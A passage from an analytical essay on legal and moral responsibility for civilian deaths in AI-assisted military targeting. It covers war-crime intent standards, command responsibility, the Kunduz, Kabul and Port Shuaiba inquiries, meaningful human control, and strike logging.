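Armed forces rarely vote on strikes, which seriously weakens the comparison with committees. Normally a commander decides and everyone else advises. The three-officer board would then be a staff meeting, and its findings on P and Q would be advice. The commander could read that B and C opposed the strike and refuse it. If she approved it, the decision would be hers. The theorem gives a reason for this arrangement, because a person who can force any outcome can be held accountable for every feature of it.

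A commander who can only accept or refuse the entries on a list can prevent any strike, but whatever her rank, she cannot order one on the correct building if nobody has told her which building that is. She is fully responsible for what she refuses, but she is morally responsible for what she approves only to the extent that she knew, or should have found out, what she was approving.

The number of decisions matters too. A commander who rules on 20 strikes in an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each, enough to ask the intelligence office when it last photographed the building. With 200 strikes she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will mostly be approving what the offices have told her. One test of whether she made the decision is whether it would have changed if she had reached a different answer on something only she was supposed to weigh, such as the military value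 of the target. If she would have signed anyway, the strike depended only on the findings on P and Q, as it would have if the software had sent it straight to the pilot.

She may still be responsible for accepting that pace if she could have slowed the work down or sent half the list back. If her superior set the pace and refused to change it, much of the responsibility is his. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes that officials choose a scheme of accountability as if they did not know which post each of them would hold. Someone who might turn out to be the lieutenant in the field would reject a scheme that blamed only the lieutenant, and would want consequences for the people who designed, bought and tested the weapon. The article also argues that a scheme that did not hold the lieutenant accountable at all would be unacceptable.

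He has taught military ethics to future officers and has seen the simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics. These simulations indirectly affect which weapons the armed forces buy, and the ones he saw contained no civilians. A commander can answer for using the bomb she had. But if she had no smaller bomb because the simulation included no civilians for a large one to harm, the people who relied on the simulation should answer for that.

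## What the law and military inquiries can assign to individuals

To convict someone, a criminal court must find that the person committed a specific crime with the state of mind that crime requires. On the public evidence, few of the people who contributed to the Minab strike meet those conditions. The law can also hold their commanders and the state they serve responsible, and armed forces can discipline people who have committed no war crime.

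The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains the most widely used rules on individual responsibility. The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia have not joined it. The court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has joined, but a trial over Minab would probably have to be in a national court, most plausibly an American court martial.

### Criminal intent and the mistaken recommendation

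The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. Under Article 30, the person must mean to carry out the act, and must either mean to cause its result or know that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

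The major who approved the strike on the baker meant to hit a supply truck. Proving that forty seconds was too short would have shown only that she was careless. Bo explains that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, so an accident involving military AI does not meet their definitions if nobody intended the harm or knew of it. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

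The Gaza casualty limits fit better under a separate war crime, that of launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An officer who signs a form with an estimate of 18 casualties cannot say he expected none. The prosecutor would still have to prove that 18 was clearly excessive for that target.

A recklessness standard would make more people criminally liable. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Its judges held that someone who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully", the word used in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read Article 30 more narrowly. Bo expects courts to move towards "risk-based mens rea" in response to cases involving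 AI (*mens rea* is a crime's mental element). Guilt would then depend on whether the user could foresee and understand the risk.

Whether the law requires intent or accepts recklessness could decide whether an officer is convicted. Suppose he approves strikes on 50 named men and knows that about one name in ten is wrong, the rate that Abraham's sources gave for Lavender. The chance that at least one of the men is a civilian is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent, so the officer knows almost for certain that a civilian will die. But a court would normally examine each strike separately, and each time the officer thinks the man is probably a fighter. On a strict reading of intent, the court would probably acquit him of all 50. If recklessness were enough, it could convict him for any strike on a civilian because he knew of the 10 percent risk, unless it thought the risk justified.

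A recklessness standard would not cover everyone who ought to have checked. Centcom staff who believed that Maven would flag old data were not aware of the risk they were taking, so they were at most negligent. The UN mission's finding that the United States knew of a substantial risk would help convict only a person who had that knowledge. The standard also gives armed forces an incentive to protect their approvers by never telling them the error rate. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is hard to prove against an officer who was not told.

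American military law has a lesser offence for carelessness, dereliction of duty, which requires no intent to harm anybody. A service member commits it by neglecting a duty that he or she knew of or should have known of, as the analyst did who left the baker's address on the list. The charge tends to fall on junior people, whose duties are specific, more than on officials who decide how many analysts there will be. Bo worries that courts will put too much responsibility on operators, the problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Bo cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a forced error, a human mistake that earlier decisions about the system had made inevitable.

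### Commanders and people under orders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers command responsibility. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or "should have known", that they were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report them. The crimes must also result from his failure to control those forces properly. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, such as most defence ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

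Article 28 does not get around the problem of intent. Its "should have known" standard is close to negligence, but it applies only if the commander's subordinates committed a crime. If the major lacked criminal intent, she committed no war crime, and the general who commands the air campaign is not liable under this article. A prosecutor also cannot treat the software as the guilty subordinate. The legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro makes this point in the title of an article that Bo cites, "A Weapon is No Subordinate".

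Command responsibility would apply if officers approved attacks on people they knew were civilians and their general ignored signs that they were doing so. Even then, a general can escape conviction partly because he was far from his troops. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, for murder, rape and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

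Subordinates often say they were following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows this defence to a war crime only if the person had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. American courts martial apply a similar test. At the 1971 trial of Lieutenant William Calley for killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge told the jury to ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that an order to kill them was unlawful.

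A Tomahawk crew that receives coordinates would easily pass this test, but it hardly needs to, since a crew that does not know the target is a school has no criminal intent anyway. The defence matters more for someone who does know. An analyst who told his superior that a list was full of civilians, and was then ordered to pass it on, would have to argue that the order was not manifestly unlawful. A recommendation from software is not an order at all, so "the system told me to" is no defence under Article 33. (A missile officer who sees only matching codes has the opposite difficulty, because the codes cannot show that a launch order is unlawful.)

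### Precautions and the responsibility of the state

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I comes closest to describing what went wrong at Minab. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable given the military and other circumstances, so a headquarters that can choose when to attack has to do more than one that cannot. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

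The Rome Statute has no separate crime of failing to take precautions, but such a failure can make the state responsible. A state is responsible when its armed forces breach its international obligations, even if soldiers disobey orders, and nobody has to identify a guilty officer. It does not matter that the relevant knowledge about Minab was spread among several people, because they all worked for the same government. Lawyers disagree over whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the ban on attacking civilians. Failure to verify a target is easier to establish, because it depends on what the state could have done.

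In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers trying to locate a military supply agency had put it in the wrong place on the map. The databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, because others had given the aircrew the wrong target and senior leaders the wrong information.

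A stronger country can usually refuse to compensate a weaker one. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts generally will not let individuals sue a foreign state over its military operations. When a state does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, and the people in the targeting chain may never hear about it.

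### Kunduz, Kabul and Port Shuaiba

Most people who make a fatal mistake in a military operation are never tried in court. Their own service investigates them and may reprimand them, remove them from command or take no action.

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Port Shuaiba, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 people in an Afghan hospital | 10 Afghan civilians | 6 American soldiers |
| Who investigated | An Army general from outside the Afghanistan command | The Air Force inspector general | Investigators for US Army Central |
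| Finding about individuals | Some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war | No misconduct or negligence | None in the unredacted parts |
| Result | 16 people disciplined, no criminal charges | No discipline | No discipline recommended |

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz for about half an hour. Its crew had received the coordinates of an intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing, and a communications failure left them without the list of protected sites. When they entered the coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an empty field, because the aircraft had moved away from a suspected missile threat. The crew looked for a building that matched the verbal description and chose the hospital, which was several hundred metres from the right building.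 Later the sensors pointed at the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, and nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it.

General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. That explains why no one was charged with war crimes, but prosecutors could have considered dereliction of duty, which requires no such intent. Commanders instead used administrative penalties, including reprimands, counselling and one removal from command. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, but the American and Afghan governments never gave the required consent.

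The Kabul strike came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at the airport. A drone crew followed a white Toyota driven by Zemerai Ahmadi, an aid worker, because they believed it carried explosives. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in deadly Afghan drone strike* (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general, concluded that the people involved genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. He found that they had been too quick to fit what they saw to the intelligence, and that communication had broken down. He thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

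An honest belief rules out intent, but not carelessness. Said rejected negligence as well. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, blamed a breakdown in "process, execution and procedural events", according to Military Times' *No military personnel will be punished for Afghanistan air strike* (2021). Of these, at least execution consists of actions by particular people.

The decision on discipline went to the generals who led Central Command and Special Operations Command, according to The Independent's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021). They recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed. In September, one of the generals, Kenneth McKenzie, had publicly called himself fully responsible for the strike, by which he meant role-responsibility. He faced no penalty and went on to advise on whether others should be disciplined.

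The difference between Kunduz and Kabul may be partly due to how specific the rules were. At Kunduz, investigators could compare what the crew did with existing requirements, such as matching a building to its coordinates. In the Kabul case, Said recommended adding a person to each strike team to challenge its conclusions. Nobody could be at fault for failing to do that job before it existed, but if the Pentagon creates the post, a later inquiry could question the person who held it.

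Port Shuaiba was a failure to protect soldiers rather than a mistaken attack, but its inquiry is the clearest example of the effect an investigation's terms can have. Before the war with Iran, commanders moved an Army Reserve unit's operations centre from a base to a commercial port in Kuwait because they judged that Iran was less likely to attack it there. On 1 March 2026, a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38 a.m., and soldiers left their bunkers. About 20 minutes later, a drone that no radar had detected came through the roof.

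The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent deaths, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press article in The Straits Times. Soldiers' sworn statements in the same report conflict with this conclusion. One soldier said that the bunker had no doors and that troops were still filling sandbags on the day the war began. According to *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, a syndicated ABC News story published by KJLH, another told investigators that the Army's regional command had said counter-drone equipment for the site "was not a priority".

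An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the investigators had looked for the facts and circumstances of the attack, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The official added that the Army would have reconsidered if the investigators had found malfeasance, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. The fact that the investigators recommended no discipline is therefore weak evidence that nobody deserved it.

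The inquiry was a 15-6, named after the Army regulation that governs it. The Kunduz inquiry, which led to 16 penalties, was also a 15-6, so the type of inquiry cannot explain the difference. Under the regulation, the officer who orders an inquiry appoints the investigators and writes their questions. Suppose two investigators look into the baker's death and both report accurately. One is asked to explain how the van was hit and suggest improvements, and she reports that the depot list was poorly maintained. The other is asked to determine whether anyone neglected a duty, and he reports that the analyst read about the move in April and left the address on the list.

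US Army Central ordered the Port Shuaiba inquiry, but it and Central Command had made the decision to use the port. Patrick Frank, the general who led Army forces in the Middle East at the time, has since been nominated for promotion. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked Congress for an outside investigation. Outside investigators might reach the same conclusion, but people would have better reason to believe it.

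Witnesses who fear punishment say less, which is a good argument for inquiries that do not look for culprits. The Air Force therefore runs two investigations after serious aircraft accidents. One offers witnesses confidentiality and looks for ways to prevent another crash, while the other gathers evidence that the public and the courts may use. Running two investigations after a mistaken strike would cost more, but the military would no longer have to use a finding about process as a substitute for one about the people involved.

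### Meaningful human control and the American directive

Meaningful human control is the best-known proposal for keeping someone answerable for automated weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, such as the presence of children. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. Maven at Minab arguably failed the second condition, since some staff who relied on it seem to have misunderstood what it checked.

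The proposal would make the approver or commander answerable, provided that person could control the result. Someone who lacks time or information may not have that control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission in 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. A rule that requires only an approval button would not change the major's situation.

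Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the demand for control is too strict for military use, because it assumes that a person must manage every move the machine makes. They would treat machines the way many Western armies already treat subordinates, with the commander stating the purpose, setting limits on risk and leaving the details to others. The commander would be answerable for the limits. They note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has itself moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But a machine, unlike a human subordinate, can't be blamed for ignoring the commander's purpose, so again nobody would be responsible for a failure the commander could not foresee.

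A Pentagon directive, last known to have been revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before their development and again before their use, so investigators can identify some of the officials involved. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, like the Red Cross's, leaves out software that only proposes a target, such as a school, to a person who then approves it.

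In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. It is unclear whether the update has appeared, and Military Times' account of the later hearing still refers to the 2023 directive. Tan (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

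The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV reports that the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the armed forces may need fully autonomous ones. It also keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. A commander who only monitors what the software starts will have less control than the major had but the same formal responsibility.

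### Moving responsibility to the institutions

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson thinks that responsibility should follow control. His example is a move that helped the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Simpson expects military software to give similarly unexpected advice, such as sending a tank into streets where doctrine calls for infantry. A commander could not judge such a plan on its merits. She could judge it only by the system's general reliability, which other people would have tested before she received it.

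Simpson would not blame her if she used the system as instructed and the plan failed. Responsibility would rest mainly with the people and bodies that authorised the system and regulate its use. She would also have no claim to praise if the plan succeeded.

Lukas Filler takes nearly the opposite view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. A ship's captain may lose her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep, because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler thinks commanders who use AI have the same responsibility, and that acting on its output without question is no better than ordering fire on an unverified report.

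Simpson's argument is more persuasive for plans that nobody can check. At Minab, an officer would have learned more about the building from a recent photograph than from any figure for Maven's general reliability. Article 57 also places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and an office that approved the software years earlier cannot perform that duty for them. Simpson's argument does apply to the staff's mistaken belief that Maven checked for old data, because whoever brought the system into service could have corrected that belief.

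Blaming an institution may still leave no individual to blame. Holland Michel points out that developers and testers who act in good faith cannot fairly be blamed for a fault that nobody knew about. Simpson accepts that there may be nobody to blame for a wrongful death, but only if the system exposes civilians to less risk than a force without it would, and to as little as the technology allows. An institution needs records of its errors to show that it meets these conditions. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked at the same congressional hearing how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. If it isn't checking, it cannot use Simpson's argument to excuse a wrongful death for which nobody is to blame.

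It may also be hard to say which institution authorised a system. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 memorandum that makes one small office central to the Pentagon's work on autonomous systems. The office will coordinate investment and design a new way of buying these systems, but the military services will still do most of the buying. After a failure, the office and the services could each blame the other.

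Between the developers and the users there are also people whose job is to make a new system work with the old ones. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, call them integrators and think they get too little attention. The paper is about AI that advises on whether to start a war, but one of its examples involves an ordinary phone. American officials discussed an impending attack on Yemen in a Signal group chat, and a journalist was included because an automatic update had stored his number under an official's name. The encryption worked, but trained integrators would also have examined the phone's other functions.

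The Minab record failed at a similar connection, between the system that held the analyst's note and the database that supplied the targets. Naming an integrator for each connection would give investigators someone to question about it. The arrangement fails if the integrator can report a bad connection but lacks the budget or authority to repair it.

The legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for each new weapon or method of warfare is supposed to catch some problems earlier. In *Integrators at War*, an earlier version of their article, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) doubt that this review can be conclusive for AI that advises on going to war, because nobody can fully determine in advance how such AI will behave.

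Mitja Sienknecht has proposed "proxy responsibility", in which a person or body agrees in advance to answer for software's contribution, since software cannot answer for itself. She would give this role to an oversight body for military AI. After a strike that went wrong, the victims' families and the legislature would at least know whom to hold to account. No one can accept criminal guilt on another's behalf, so the proxy could owe only an explanation, compensation or a resignation. A proxy without the power to switch the system off would take the blame for strikes it could not prevent. The body would also need to see the military's records, and a government that withholds them from its legislature may well withhold them from an oversight body too.

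### Records of what the approver saw

Filler argues that AI can make it easier to say who was responsible, though many writers fear the opposite. Human judgment under stress has always been opaque, and officers' memories are poor evidence of what they considered and rejected, but software can record both. He distinguishes this record from accountability, which exists only when a person has to answer for what the record shows. He attributes any gap in accountability to the choices of institutions, not to the technology.

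The Aegis recordings support him, since without them Admiral Fogarty would have had only the Vincennes crew's testimony that the airliner was descending. A useful log for a targeting system would preserve what the approver's screen displayed, the date of every record used to produce that display, any warning, and what the approver opened before deciding. Suppose investigators had such a log for a strike on a school listed as a barracks.

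| What the log shows | Who has most to explain | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| The screen warned that the record was old, and the approver dismissed the warning | The approver | Recklessness, if the approver understood the warning |
| The database held a warning that never reached the screen | Whoever connected the two and tested the connection | Possibly dereliction of duty, but little against the approver |
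| There was no warning, but the screen showed a record from 2013 | The approver and the reviewers | Negligence, and a failure to take feasible precautions |
| The screen showed neither a warning nor a date | Whoever specified and authorised the screen | A failure by the state to verify, and perhaps no individual fault |

The table also shows how a log could clear an approver. One who faced the last screen would have good evidence that the fault lay elsewhere, so junior officers may benefit more from logs than their superiors do.

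A log can show that a date was on the screen, but not that anybody read it. Officers who know they are being recorded may open every document briefly without reading it. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics, told the hearing that some AI systems may be hard to audit afterwards. Investigators would at least need to know which version of the model was running. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires software teams to record the models and main datasets they use when AI helps them write code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also keeps developers accountable for that code, but it does not require a record of what an officer saw before a strike.

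Secrecy could prevent inquiries from assigning responsibility to individuals. More than 50 pages of the Port Shuaiba report are blank in the version the soldiers' families received. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA has proposed a modest first step: requiring the Pentagon to state in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI was involved in each incident. The Pentagon would need staff to find that out, but its inspector general reported in May 2026 that it had lost or reassigned staff working on civilian harm and that funding for their data platform had ended. Congress could require each command to copy its strike logs to the inspector general within a day, so that a commander who later orders an inquiry would not control the only evidence.
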